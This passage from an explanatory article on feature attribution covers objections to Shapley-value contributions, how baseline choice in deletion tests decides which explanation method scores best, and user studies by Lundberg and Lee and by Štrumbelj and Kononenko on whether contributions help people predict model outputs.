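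This objection doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible rule. A defender can still reply that a contribution is meant to account for a difference from the average, not to be a slope. I think that reply is correct, but people do use contributions in the way Bilodeau and colleagues warn against. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a smooth model responds to small changes in ten features.

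### Tests that depend on a baseline

When no ground truth is available, researchers often use a deletion test. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how fast the prediction falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best explanation method in this test depends on the replacement, even for a linear model. If the tester replaces features with zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal. If the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

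The linear example shows how this happens. At (12, 3), where the prediction is 35, altering one feature changes the prediction as follows:

| Alteration | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | −24 | +9 |
| Replace with the average | −4 | −3 |
| Add noise, average result | +1 | −1.5 |

Except for their signs, the values in the first row are the uncentred effects and those in the second row are the centred contributions. The last row contains half of each coefficient. Each kind of explanation matches the results of its own test, so the choice of replacement largely determines which explanation does best.

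Picard and colleagues found the same instability when they compared more than 15 methods on an image classifier. The reverse test, insertion, starts from a fully altered image and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the methods' scores came from images unlike any real ones. Rahnama and colleagues also found that the explanations with the best deletion scores were often not the closest to their ground truth.

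### Whether contributions help people

Defenders of contributions can also cite experiments in which Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in two simple stories. In the first, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1. In the second, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Participants' answers (30 people for the first story, 52 for the second) agreed much more with SHAP than with the competing methods. This supports the Shapley value as a fair division, but it doesn't show that people who receive such numbers understand a model better.

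Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested understanding directly, with 122 computer science students. Each student studied seven examples of a model's predictions and then had eight minutes to predict four new cases with pencil and paper. One model predicted how often crickets chirp, which depended only on temperature. The other predicted the share of insects killed by an insecticide, which depended on its type and amount. Every student did one round without explanations and then a second round in which the examples included each feature's contribution. Some repeated the same task, and others switched to the other one. The researchers ranked the students' errors, so a lower rank means better predictions:

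| Group | Task | Without contributions | With contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 |
| Same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 |
| Switched, first-year students | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 |
| Switched, first-year students | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 |
| Switched, fourth-year students | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 |
| Switched, fourth-year students | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 |

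All six improvements were statistically significant, though one only narrowly. The cricket examples all shared a base value of 112 chirps, and the insecticide examples all shared one of 47%. An alert student could have found these values by subtracting the contributions from the prediction.

Students always saw the contributions in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement, even among students who switched tasks. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this unlikely because the tasks were short and simple. A bigger limitation is that they tested contributions only against giving no explanation. Contributions of zero showed students which features to ignore, and a plain list of the relevant features might have helped them just as much.
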